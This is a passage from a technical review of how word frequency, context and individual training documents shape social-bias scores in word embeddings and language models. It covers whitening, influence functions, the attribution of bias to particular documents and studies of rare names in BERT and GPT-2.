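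Name frequency could also be a proxy for a real difference in context. In areas with more Black residents, more of the tweets are probably by Black users, who may mention people called Jamel or Ebony as friends and relatives. The names would then be more frequent and appear in more favourable contexts, so controlling for frequency would remove the effects of both frequency and context.

Controlling for name frequency reduced the coefficient for implicit bias to 0.06, while controlling for the Black share of the population reduced it only to 0.12. This suggests that the names themselves matter, but the difference is small relative to the margins of error. Name frequency may also have had the larger effect because the names in the tweets are a better guide than the census to who was using Twitter.

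The researchers started every area's model from the same vectors, so a name that hardly appeared in the local tweets would have stayed close to its starting position, while a common name could move to fit local usage. Name frequency could therefore also affect the WEAT score, even if pleasant and unpleasant words were equally common.

An experiment could separate these explanations by deleting tweets at random until Black names had the same relative frequency in every area. Valentini and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the words "african" and "european". It showed that frequency can distort comparisons between ethnic groups, but it did not use first names or compare pleasant with unpleasant words.

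The tweet study also can't show whether Black names appear in more unpleasant contexts overall, because it only compares areas. The differences between areas could be spurious even if the average association is real. Suppose the WEAT score in every area were 0.5 plus an amount that depended only on name frequency. Controlling for frequency would then remove any correlation between the scores and racial attitudes, but the 0.5 would remain, and it could come from unpleasant contexts found everywhere.

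### Evening out the embedding

Some evidence on the average association comes from the whitening study by Ono and colleagues, which corrected embeddings for anisotropy. Whitening first subtracts the average vector μ, then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, z is the new one, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The transformation shrinks directions with a lot of variation and stretches those with little. Of the transformations that do this, Ono and colleagues chose ZCA whitening because it changes the vectors least.

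As an invented example, suppose the average vector is zero and the standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Two words with vectors (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.97, because the first axis dominates. Dividing each number by the standard deviation of its axis gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is only 0.60 because the difference on the second axis now counts for more.

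The researchers tested GloVe, word2vec, the contextual models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa retrained with SimCSE, a method that spreads sentence vectors apart. For the contextual models, they averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences. Before whitening, the average cosine between random vectors was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.19 in GloVe and 0.997 in GPT-2, where almost all vectors pointed the same way. After whitening, it was at most 0.04 in every model.

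Whitening changed the significance of 22 of the 70 WEAT results. None of the 10 that became significant concerned race. Some of these 10 suggest that the uncorrected scores were wrong. For example, GPT-2 associated weapons with pleasantness more strongly than it did musical instruments (d = −0.87), and whitening reversed this (d = 1.05).

In the three race tests, whitening removed 8 of the 17 results that had been significant, compared with only 4 of the 27 in the other tests. The table shows the effect sizes before and after whitening, with an asterisk for p < 0.05:

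| | 32 names per group | 16 names, 25 words per list | 16 names, 8 words per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.95* → 0.24 | 1.32* → 0.81* | 1.32* → 0.81* |
| word2vec | 0.67* → 0.22 | 1.31* → 0.78* | 1.31* → 0.78* |
| GPT-2 | 1.24* → 0.57* | 0.94* → −0.33 | 0.91* → −0.27 |
| BERT | 0.55* → −0.30 | 1.19* → 0.31 | 1.18* → 0.41 |
| RoBERTa | 0.48* → 0.60* | 0.32 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.54 |
| BERT with SimCSE | 0.50* → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.46 |
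| RoBERTa with SimCSE | 0.73* → 0.93* | 0.86* → 1.07* | 0.65* → 1.04* |

In both static embeddings, the association disappeared with the longer lists of names but remained fairly strong with the shorter ones. However, the two tests with 16 names may not be separate evidence. They are supposed to use different pleasant and unpleasant words, but their effect sizes match to two decimal places in both GloVe and word2vec, before and after whitening, which suggests that both tests used the same words.

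Frequency could explain why the race results were fragile. Mu and Viswanath had found that the directions in which static embeddings vary most are related to word frequency, and whitening shrinks those directions. If frequency had been moving common names closer to pleasant words, whitening should have weakened the effect. But Ono and colleagues did not count how often the names or the other words occur, and whitening also shrinks strong directions that represent topics. In RoBERTa with SimCSE, the race effects grew. The researchers do not attribute the pattern to frequency. They suggest it may depend on how the sets of words are positioned relative to the strongest directions, but leave the cause open.

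We also don't know how much of a frequency effect whitening would remove. If it removed all of it, the remaining effects of about 0.8 in GloVe and word2vec would have to come from something else, most likely context. Researchers could check by whitening an embedding trained on a shuffled corpus, where any remaining difference between common and rare words would have to come from frequency. Ono and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the models are less biased, and recommend reporting scores from before and after whitening.

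### Counting the words near names

Rare names cause a second problem because their vectors are less precise. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate this uncertainty for GloVe. In an embedding of twentieth-century American texts, the uncertainty fell steadily as words became more common. Random errors in individual names should partly cancel out over a list of 16 or 32, but a frequency effect that moves all the rare names in the same direction would not.

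Counting co-occurrences would be a more direct test, since Valentini and colleagues found no clear relationship between their PMI-based score and word frequency. For names, this would mean comparing how often pleasant and unpleasant words appear near each group. In an invented corpus, European-American names appear near pleasant words 3,000 times and near unpleasant words 2,000 times. African-American names are a hundred times rarer, and appear near pleasant words 30 times and near unpleasant words 20 times. The ratio is 1.5 for both groups, so the comparison shows no difference between them despite the gap in frequency.

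Rarity would still make the result less certain. If we treat the co-occurrences as independent, the 95% interval for one ratio divided by the other runs from 0.57 to 1.77. The corpus could therefore contain a considerable bias in either direction, and only more text that mentions the rarer names would narrow the interval.

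## Can an association be traced to particular documents?

Researchers can trace an association in an embedding to a fairly small set of documents, but seldom to a single one. The main evidence comes from the 2019 version of *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, in which Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues predicted how removing a given document from its corpus would change a GloVe embedding. Removing ten of the 29,344 articles in a small Wikipedia corpus reduced the association of science with men and the arts with women by 40%. However, the most influential articles often contained rare test words, so the method may partly be finding articles to which the WEAT score is unusually sensitive.

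### What it would take to remove each document

Brunet and colleagues call the effect of a document on a bias score its differential bias. If B(w) is the score of an embedding trained on the whole corpus and B(w̃) is the score of one trained without document d, then

Δ_d B = B(w) − B(w̃)

A document's differential bias is the amount by which the bias score falls when the document is removed from the training corpus. If removing an article lowers a WEAT effect size from 1.00 to 0.98, the article's differential bias is 0.02. The definition works for any score, and it also applies to paragraphs and groups of documents.

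Measuring differential bias directly would mean retraining the embedding without each document in turn, which is too slow. A desktop computer with 16 processor cores could train fewer than a dozen embeddings of the Wikipedia corpus in two hours. At that rate, retraining once without each article would take over 200 days.

Retraining once per article would not be enough either. GloVe starts from random vectors, so two embeddings of the same text get different WEAT scores. Across ten embeddings of the unchanged Wikipedia corpus, the science–arts score averaged 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A typical article barely changes the score, so this variation would hide its effect.

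### Predicting the new vectors

GloVe suits this problem because it counts all co-occurrences before training begins. The matrix of counts, X, is the sum of the matrices for the individual documents. Removing document d therefore just means subtracting its own counts:

X̃ = X − X^(d)

To predict how this changes the vectors, Brunet and colleagues used influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise a total error, or loss, J. At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero, which means that no small change in θ would reduce the loss. Removing a document gives a slightly different loss, J̃, whose gradient at the old parameters is no longer zero. Close to θ, the gradient changes at a roughly constant rate, given by a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, H. The new minimum θ̃ is where the new gradient reaches zero:

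0 ≈ ∇J̃(θ) + H (θ̃ − θ)

Solving for θ̃ gives

θ̃ ≈ θ − H⁻¹ ∇J̃(θ)

Applied to all of GloVe's parameters, this formula is useless in practice. For the larger of the team's two corpora, the Hessian would have about 86 million rows and as many columns. The researchers therefore let only the word vectors change and held the context vectors and bias terms at their trained values. The GloVe objective then splits into a separate loss L_i for each word i, made up of the terms for that word's contexts. The word's vector w_i appears in no other word's loss, so every second derivative that involves two different words is zero. This makes the Hessian block-diagonal, with one small square block for each word and zeros everywhere else. The block for word i is

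H_i = 2 Σ_j f(X_ij) c_j c_jᵀ

where f(X_ij) is GloVe's weight for the pair, c_j is the context vector of word j, and c_j c_jᵀ is the table of products of every two numbers in c_j. With vectors of 200 numbers, each block is only 200 by 200, and the new vector for one word is

w̃_i ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹ [ ∇L_i(X̃_i) − ∇L_i(X_i) ]

The bracket contains the gradient with the reduced counts minus the gradient with the original counts. Subtracting the original gradient corrects for training stopping near the minimum rather than exactly at it.

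Suppose, for example, that each vector is a single number and "astronomy" has only two contexts: "he", with a context vector of 1, and "she", with −1. "Astronomy" occurs 100 times with "he" and 10 times with "she", and its vector of 0.6 fits both counts perfectly. Removing an article that supplies 5 of the 10 co-occurrences with "she" lowers the logarithm of that count by 0.69 and the pair's weight f from 0.18 to 0.11. The gradient changes from 0 to −0.147 and H_i is 2.36, so the predicted vector is 0.6 + 0.147/2.36, or 0.662, which is closer to "he". The true minimum is at 0.666. The prediction is slightly too small because H_i still uses the weights from before the removal.

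In plain words, the whole procedure is:

1. Train GloVe once on the full corpus and calculate the WEAT score.
2. Take a document and subtract its co-occurrences from the counts.
3. For each WEAT word whose counts have changed, calculate the new vector from the formula.
4. Calculate the WEAT score again with the new vectors, and subtract it from the original score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every document.

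The science–arts test involves only 32 words, so the program has to update at most 32 vectors for each document. The team repeated the procedure with several trained embeddings and averaged the results. Covering all 29,344 Wikipedia articles took about two hours.

### Tests on Wikipedia and the New York Times

Brunet and colleagues tested the predictions on Simple English Wikipedia and 20 years of New York Times articles. They used two of the original WEAT tests, science–arts and instruments–weapons.

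Because single articles have such small effects, the researchers removed sets of articles. For each test, they chose sets predicted to raise the score and sets predicted to lower it, from 10 to 1,000 articles for Wikipedia and from 100 to 10,000 for the Times. They then retrained five embeddings without each set and compared the average score with the prediction:

| | Simple English Wikipedia | New York Times |
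|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Words | 17 million | 976 million |
| Numbers per vector | 75 | 200 |
| **Original score (standard deviation between runs)** | | |
| Science and arts | 0.96 (0.15) | 1.14 (0.12) |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.11 (0.21) | 1.32 (0.06) |
| **Predicted and actual scores (r²)** | | |
| Science and arts | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Instruments and weapons | 0.993 | 0.997 |

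Of the 40 sets chosen by the method, 38 changed the score significantly. The other two each contained only ten Wikipedia articles. Of 36 sets chosen at random, two changed the score significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level.

The correlations are strong, but each is based on only ten sets, half chosen to raise the score and half to lower it. A high r² is easier to reach with such extreme sets than with ordinary documents. The predictions also tended to be too small, although they ranked the sets correctly.

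For comparison, the team looked for influential articles using positive PMI, which they calculated directly from the counts. Removing the articles found this way had much less effect on the Wikipedia science–arts score:

| Articles removed | Change, chosen by counting | Change, chosen by influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| **To lower the score** | | |
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
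| 300 | −67% | −187% |
| **To raise the score** | | |
| 10 | −0.5% | +32% |
| 30 | +20% | +53% |
| 100 | +15% | +79% |
| 300 | +47% | +84% |

These are averages over ten retrained embeddings. Given the variation between runs, a difference of 4% could easily be chance, but a difference of 40% could not. A fall of more than 100% means the score changed sign, so science words leaned more female than arts words. Removing 100 Wikipedia articles (0.3% of the corpus) had this effect, as did removing about 1,000 of the 1.4 million Times articles (0.07%). The increases level off because an effect size cannot exceed 2.

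The chosen articles also affected word2vec, which learns from the same text in a different way. After the team removed 10,000 Times articles chosen using GloVe, the science–arts score of a word2vec embedding fell from 1.35 to 0.11. The influence of these articles is therefore not specific to GloVe's training. More generally, WEAT scores for 2,000 random sets of words agreed fairly well between GloVe and word2vec embeddings of the Times (r² = 0.80), and between GloVe and positive PMI (0.73).

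### The articles behind the score

The appendix lists the 50 Times articles with the most influence on the science–arts score. Many of those that strengthen the association are about male scientists. The list includes obituaries of the astronomers Kaj Aage Strand, Fred Gillett, Robert Harrington and Jan Oort. Strand's has the largest differential bias, 0.38% of the original score.

The article that weakens the association most, by 0.52%, reports a study of hormone therapy, and three others in this half of the list are about oestrogen. The second-largest reduction, 0.50%, comes from "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". This article describes discrimination against women, but it weakens the measured stereotype because it puts female words near "astronomy", and differential bias depends on which words appear near each other rather than on the opinions an article expresses.

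The effects of other articles are harder to explain. "Gunman in Iowa Wrote of Plans In Five Letters" strengthens the association, and a report on the sale of the department store chain Neiman Marcus weakens it. Some influential articles contain none of the tested science or arts words, but they can still affect the association by moving the vectors of the gender words. For instance, an article on medicine that often uses "her" could move "her" closer to "science" through vocabulary that the two words share. In a few cases, an article's effect seems to be the opposite of what its content would suggest.

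### Rare words in the test

The most influential articles tend to contain the rarest test words, such as "hers" and "astronomy". At least 13 of the 50 titles mention astronomy or astronomers.

This follows from the way GloVe and WEAT work. GloVe fits the logarithm of a co-occurrence count, so an article's effect depends on the proportion of the co-occurrences it supplies. In the example above, losing 5 of 10 co-occurrences with "she" moved "astronomy" by 0.062. If the word had occurred 1,000 times with each pronoun, losing 5 would have moved it by only 0.0025, even though GloVe gives frequent pairs more weight. A rare word also has fewer contexts constraining its vector. WEAT then gives rare words such as "astronomy" and "hers" as much weight as common ones such as "science" and "she".

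It is therefore unclear whether the method finds the source of a stereotype or a weakness of the score. An obituary of a male astronomer is evidence that the Times linked men with science. But the newspaper published a great deal about science in 20 years, and removing 0.07% of its articles could hardly change its overall portrayal of scientists. Such a small removal still reverses the score, which suggests that the score depends heavily on a few words with little data. The transfer to word2vec doesn't resolve this, because the team used the same test words for both embeddings.

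One could remove the influential articles and then test science words that were not on the original list, such as "biology" and "laboratory". If these words also became less associated with male words, the articles would have carried a broader stereotype. If only "astronomy" changed, the articles would mainly have affected the test's result.

A score near zero after the removal would not show that the stereotype was gone, either. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that a WEAT effect size of zero doesn't guarantee unbiased words. For example, the science words could still be close to the male words if the arts words had moved just as close.

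Differential bias can also miss the most widespread causes. If thousands of articles describe scientists in the same masculine terms, removing any one of them barely changes the measured bias, so each has a differential bias near zero. The articles at the top of the list make unusual contributions, and they may not be the most representative of how the newspaper wrote about men and women.

### Single documents and chance

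The tests on sets of articles do not confirm the predictions for individual articles. The hormone therapy report has the largest predicted effect of any Times article, but it is a change of only 0.006 in the score, while the standard deviation between training runs was 0.12. To bring the standard error down to half the size of the effect, it would take averaging over about 3,500 embeddings trained with the article and 3,500 without it.

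Chance affects nearest neighbours as well as WEAT scores. Antoniak and Mimno, in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), trained embeddings on six fairly small corpora: court opinions from two US appeals circuits, posts from two Reddit forums, and the New York Times's sports and music coverage from 2000. They used SGNS, GloVe and two methods based on compressing a matrix, and trained 50 embeddings for each combination of settings. In some runs they kept the documents in a fixed order, and in others they shuffled them. In the rest they used a bootstrap sample, which has as many documents as the original corpus but repeats some and omits others, about 37% on average.

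Cosine similarities varied even when the text stayed the same, and for all four methods they varied more when the selection of documents changed. In SGNS embeddings of opinions from the 9th Circuit, the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" seemed to concern viability and abortion in one run, but prison and family visits in another. No word appeared in all seven lists the researchers printed.

Long documents and small corpora increased the variation. One reason is that some words are rare overall but frequent within a single document, such as a defendant's name in a court opinion. Leaving out that document can remove nearly all the evidence about the word. The same sensitivity gives a few articles strong influence over "astronomy". Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over many bootstrap samples instead of relying on a single embedding.

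*Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures stability as the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share. Anyone who can retrain the embedding could use this simple check to test a claim about a stereotyped neighbour.

More recent work on other kinds of model includes this variation in the definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) examines how removing an example changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) turn this into a statistical test of how easily one could tell from the results whether training had included the example. Their measure, μ, is the distance in standard deviations between two normal curves, one for training with the example and one for training without it.

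For the science–arts scores, μ is about 2.6 for the ten Wikipedia articles and 0.05 for the hormone therapy report, assuming that removing the documents doesn't change the spread. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test on a single retrained embedding would detect the absence of the ten articles 82% of the time. It would detect the absence of the report only 5.5% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

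Directly checking the effect of a single training example still takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small language model 2,550 times to measure the effects of removing 50 sequences, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024. Tracing behavior to individual examples also appears difficult in large language models. Rankings of individual blocks of text in *MathaMAGICal* (2026) hardly agreed between training runs, and in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) could trace only a small fraction of a model's habitual answers to a specific training example.

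### Why the effects do not simply add up

The effect of removing a set of documents is not exactly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two articles each contain 5 of the 10 co-occurrences of "astronomy" with "she". Removing either one lowers the logarithm of the count by 0.69. Removing both reduces the count to zero, and GloVe then omits the pair. Brunet and colleagues therefore calculated the effect of each set from its combined counts, although they found simple sums came close in practice.

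Removing many documents can also make the influence function less accurate, because it assumes a small change. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), using simpler models that sort data into classes. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of related examples, containing from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect. The predicted effects ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were usually too small. Brunet and colleagues found both patterns for embeddings. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the rankings were poor, so good rankings on these datasets do not guarantee good rankings elsewhere.

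### Extending the method to word2vec

Word2vec has no matrix of counts from which one could subtract a document. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, a paper first posted in 2020, extended influence functions to SGNS and other neural networks. They asked how the size of the WEAT score would change if training gave a sentence z slightly more weight:

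influence of z = −(∇WEAT)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor is the gradient of the training loss for that sentence, which describes how the loss changes as the vectors change. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives the sentence's effect on the vectors, and multiplying that by the WEAT gradient gives its effect on the score. The method is called "cross-loss" because it combines the training loss with a different function that measures bias.

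The researchers applied the method to 180,000 Wikipedia sentences that expressed a point of view, and separately to neutral rewritings of the same sentences. One of the neutral sentences that most affected the race score defines Islamophobia, and another defines Jewish self-hatred. Neither contains any of the tested names or pleasant words, but both put religious words near "hatred", which is on the unpleasant list. In the embedding, African-American names had an average cosine of 0.12 with the religious words, compared with 0.06 for European-American names. The sentences could therefore make African-American names look more unpleasant through their association with religious words. A search for sentences that insult Black people would have missed both definitions.

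To test whether the influential sentences mattered, Silva and colleagues trained the finished embedding a little further. They repeated sentences that should reduce the bias, and reversed the training steps for sentences that should increase it. For comparison, they also applied Bolukbasi and colleagues' method of subtracting a direction. The table shows the WEAT effect sizes:

| | Career and family | Maths | Arts | Race |
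|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentences with a point of view** | | | | |
| Original | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.43 | 0.53 |
| Direction subtracted | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.53 |
| Influential sentences corrected | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Neutral rewritings** | | | | |
| Original | −0.05 | 0.66 | −0.82 | 0.55 |
| Direction subtracted | −0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Influential sentences corrected | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

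The neutral text produced stronger associations than the original in every test except the one for career and family. Rewriting opinions in a neutral tone does not change who the sentences are about, so a plain statement that a man left NASA and continued in research still links "he" with science.

The corrections changed the scores well, but they don't prove that the chosen sentences caused the associations. The race correction used only five sentences, repeated many times. One of the sentences that reduce the race score describes Barack Obama returning from vacation in designer sunglasses, and "vacation" is on the pleasant list. Repeating such a sentence can cancel an association that came from elsewhere in the corpus. The career score changed sign after too many repetitions. Silva and colleagues checked their predictions by leaving out single examples and retraining, but only on artificial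 data points, not text. They also acknowledge that the method can return seemingly unrelated sentences when an association arises indirectly.

### Giving biased documents less weight

Deleting influential documents also deletes whatever else they contain. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, adjusted their weight instead, much as a historian gives less weight to an unreliable source. The method calculates each document's differential bias β and changes the counts to

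X′ = X − β X^(d)

The method removes some co-occurrences from documents that increase the bias and adds some to documents with a negative β. It then uses Brunet and colleagues' formula to update only the vectors of the WEAT words.

Averaged over ten trials on Simple English Wikipedia, the science–arts score fell 20%, from 0.577 to 0.461, and the instruments–weapons score fell 7%, from 1.04 to 0.964. Accuracy on analogies stayed at about 35%, as expected when so few vectors change. McGovern presents the correction as a proof of concept and did not test whether the reductions were statistically significant. The correction applies only to the words in one test, so users would have to repeat it for every bias they wanted to reduce.

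McGovern's original scores also differ greatly from the 0.96 and 0.11 that Brunet and colleagues reported, although both used the same 29,344 articles and almost the same settings. For instruments and weapons, the gap is more than four times the standard deviation between runs, so different random starting vectors probably don't explain it.

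## Do the same causes act in contextual embeddings and large language models?

Context affects contextual embeddings and large language models much as it affects static embeddings. The effects of word frequency are less consistent, and counts of gendered words in the training text often predict a model's behavior poorly. The evidence on context is indirect, because researchers have derived parts of language models' geometry from co-occurrence statistics for words like months and animals, but not for stereotypes.

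### One word, many vectors

A contextual model starts by looking up a static vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its layers then adjust that vector to the surrounding text. "Nurse" enters the model with the same vector in "the nurse said he was tired" and "the nurse said she was tired", but can come out with different ones. A language model also has static output vectors, called unembeddings, which it uses to score possible words.

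To test a contextual model for bias, researchers have to choose a sentence, a layer and a way to combine the pieces of a split word. Each choice can change the bias score.

Static embeddings remain useful for studying a body of text, as in the 2025 research on historical Japanese writing. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) surveys many such uses and reports that cosine similarity is the most popular measure. Many search and classification systems use contextual vectors from models like BERT.

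### Rare names in four models

In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) tested 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They labelled each name with the gender and racial group most common among its bearers. They counted how often each name appeared in the models' training text, using public reconstructions where the original was unavailable.

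White men's names had the highest median count in all four corpora, but rarity depended on gender as well as race. In Wikipedia, the median was 28,455 for white men's names, 21,857 for Black men's, 5,968 for white women's and 1,566 for Black women's. Rare names were also more likely to be split into multiple tokens. BERT has a single token for 62% of the white men's names but only 8% of the Black women's.

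To measure bias, Wolfe and Caliskan took each name's vector from the sentence "This person's name is [name]", averaging the pieces of split names. They gave it the single-word version of a WEAT score and correlated the scores with the names' frequencies:

| | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minority names** | | | | |
| Pleasant over unpleasant, 25 words per list | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
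| Pleasant over unpleasant, 8 words per list | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| **Women's names** | | | | |
| Career over family | −0.55 | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| Maths over arts | −0.31 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Science over arts | −0.30 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

The correlation of 0.49 means that BERT's vectors for rarer minority names were closer to the unpleasant words, relative to the pleasant ones, as expected if rarity moved names toward unpleasant words. But the correlation disappeared with the shorter lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and there was little sign of it in the other models, except T5 with the shorter lists. A general effect of rarity should not depend so much on the choice of words.

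Women's names showed the opposite pattern in BERT, where more common names leaned more strongly towards family and the arts. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that a female name's stereotyped associations grow stronger the more often it appears in the training text, which would be an effect of context. In GPT-2, however, common women's names leaned slightly towards maths and science.

Splitting makes these correlations harder to interpret. A split name's vector is an average of the vectors of its fragments, which also occur in other words, so the name's associations may partly come from those words. Because rare names are split far more often, the effects of rarity and splitting are hard to separate.

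In all four models, the vectors of rare names changed less with context than those of common names. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit passages containing the name "Taylor", replaced it with each of the other names in turn, and calculated the average cosine similarity between each name's vectors across the passages. This average was higher for rarer names, and its rank correlation with name frequency was between −0.52 and −0.76 in the layers they reported. If a rare name has an unpleasant association, a friendly sentence may therefore do less to offset it than it would for a common name.

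Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, meaning that they had learned too closely the few contexts in which these names appeared. This conclusion relied on a second finding, that rare names moved further from their starting vectors. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported that a coding error had affected that measurement. After the correction, the relationship between a name's frequency and how far it moved was no longer significant, so there is now little direct evidence of overfitting.

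Common names can also have misleading associations, because a single famous person may dominate the contexts in which a name appears. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) had language models complete the phrase "Donald is a". The endings differed substantially from those for other names and were often more negative than average.

### Why common words look less similar in BERT

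For words in general, frequency seems to have the opposite effect in BERT from its effect in static embeddings. In static embeddings trained on the shuffled corpora of Valentini and colleagues, common words had high cosines with one another. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT the cosine makes common words look less similar than people judge them to be.

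They used pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled as having the same meaning in both sentences or different meanings. Even among pairs with the same meaning, the cosine similarity between the word's two embeddings fell as the word became more common, and this held after they accounted for how many senses the word has. They then classed a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8. In the tenth of the examples with the most common words, experts had labelled 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but the cosine rule classed only 25% that way.

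Zhou and colleagues think the reason is that a common word's vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they took the vectors from ten sentences and found the smallest sphere that contained them. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of word frequency.

They explained in two dimensions how this could lower the cosine. Seen from the origin, a circle of radius r with its centre at distance D covers an angle of

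2 · arcsin(r / D)

Suppose another word's vector just touches the edge of this circle, and two uses count as similar if their vectors are within 20 degrees of each other. If D is 10 and r is 2, the circle covers 23 degrees, and most of it is within 20 degrees of the other word's vector. If r is 4, the circle covers 47 degrees, and less than half of it is within that limit. A greater share of the uses in the larger circle therefore fall outside the limit. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain why common words are less similar to themselves in different sentences.

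The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, because Valentini and colleagues compared random pairs of words, while Zhou and colleagues accounted for how similar people consider the words. In both cases, the same cosine can mean different things for common and rare words. If this applies to group words, a common word such as "he" could have a lower cosine with an attribute word than a rarer group word does, even when people consider both equally related to the attribute word. Zhou and colleagues did not test bias scores.

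The problem also has no simple correction. When the team used cosines to predict people's similarity ratings, adding word frequency to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* describes a later method that adjusts each vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that this solves the problem.

### Frequency in newer models

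Evidence from newer models is limited. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five small open models sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday" and asked which of two names better filled the blank. After accounting for gender, age and race, they found that all five models favoured more popular names. Only three favoured typically white names. The number of tokens in a name made no visible difference.

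We can conclude little about rare names from these results, because every name came from lists of the 500 most popular in the United States. The researchers also measured popularity by the number of babies given a name, which is only a rough guide to how often the name appears in training text. The order of the names affected the models' choices much more than popularity did. The models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the name listed first as the one listed second.

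*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that word frequency affects how language models judge whether one statement follows from another. The models made more mistakes when the correct answer went against the usual pattern of word frequencies. The study did not cover social groups.

None of these researchers trained a contextual model on shuffled text, the test that gave the clearest evidence about static embeddings. Without it, an apparent effect of frequency in BERT or a large language model could partly reflect the different contexts of common and rare words.

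### Months, animals and co-occurrence

Two papers from 2026 use co-occurrence statistics to predict how language models arrange related words. Both build on the theory of word2vec described earlier, in which the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence matrix M determine the vectors.

Karkada and colleagues studied words such as the months. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Each month's row in the matrix is therefore nearly the same list of numbers, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves, and the two strongest complete one cycle a year. Apart from a constant factor, they give month number t the coordinates

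( cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12) )

This places the months in a circle, with January opposite July. The circle appears in both word embeddings and the internal vectors of a large language model. Similar reasoning predicts a curved line for historical years and a rough map for US states, and these also appear in both kinds of model.

In the word embeddings, the months still formed a circle after the team erased all co-occurrences between months from the matrix. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" still co-occur with some months more than others, which is enough to put the months in order. Stereotyped words may stay together for the same reason after researchers remove their direct links to "he" and "she". The team did not repeat this deletion with a large language model, which they would have had to retrain.

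Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same approach to categories within categories. A bird is an animal, for example, and an animal is an organism. They found that words co-occur more often, relative to chance, when they are closer in this hierarchy. If d is the number of steps between two words, M is approximately

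M = 1.967 · e^(−1.235 d)

"Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", so M is 0.17. "Bird" and "tree" are four steps apart, so M is 0.01. These numbers determine which distinctions are strongest in the embedding. Consider only "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". The pattern that separates the animals from the plants has a strength (eigenvalue) of

1.967 + 0.17 − 0.01 − 0.01 ≈ 2.1

The pattern that separates "bird" from "fish" has a strength of only about 1.8 (1.967 − 0.17), so the embedding should represent broad categories before finer ones.

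Nava and Wyart confirmed this order in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In Gemma they tested the unembeddings, which are fixed vectors, so their result doesn't show how a word's vector changes in a particular sentence. Karkada and colleagues examined internal vectors, but they acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover how a model adapts to context. For instance, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the sentence made clear that it was the month, the circle became more regular in later layers.

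Neither paper deals with gender or ethnicity. The results make it plausible that shared contexts also shape stereotyped associations in language models, but nobody has shown that these theories predict the strength of a link like the one between "nurse" and "she".

### When the sentence contradicts the stereotype

A contextual model could in principle correct a stereotype by using the rest of the sentence. *Is She Even Relevant?* tested this with a Dutch BERT model trained from scratch for the study on about 26 million words from books. The researchers first trained a classifier that separated the vectors of male words, such as "king", from those of female words, such as "queen", with about 92% accuracy. They then checked whether the vector for the job in sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" fell on the male or the female side.

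The vector matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype, but only 43.7% of those that went against it. The researchers classed a job as stereotypically male or female by whether most of its workers were men or women.

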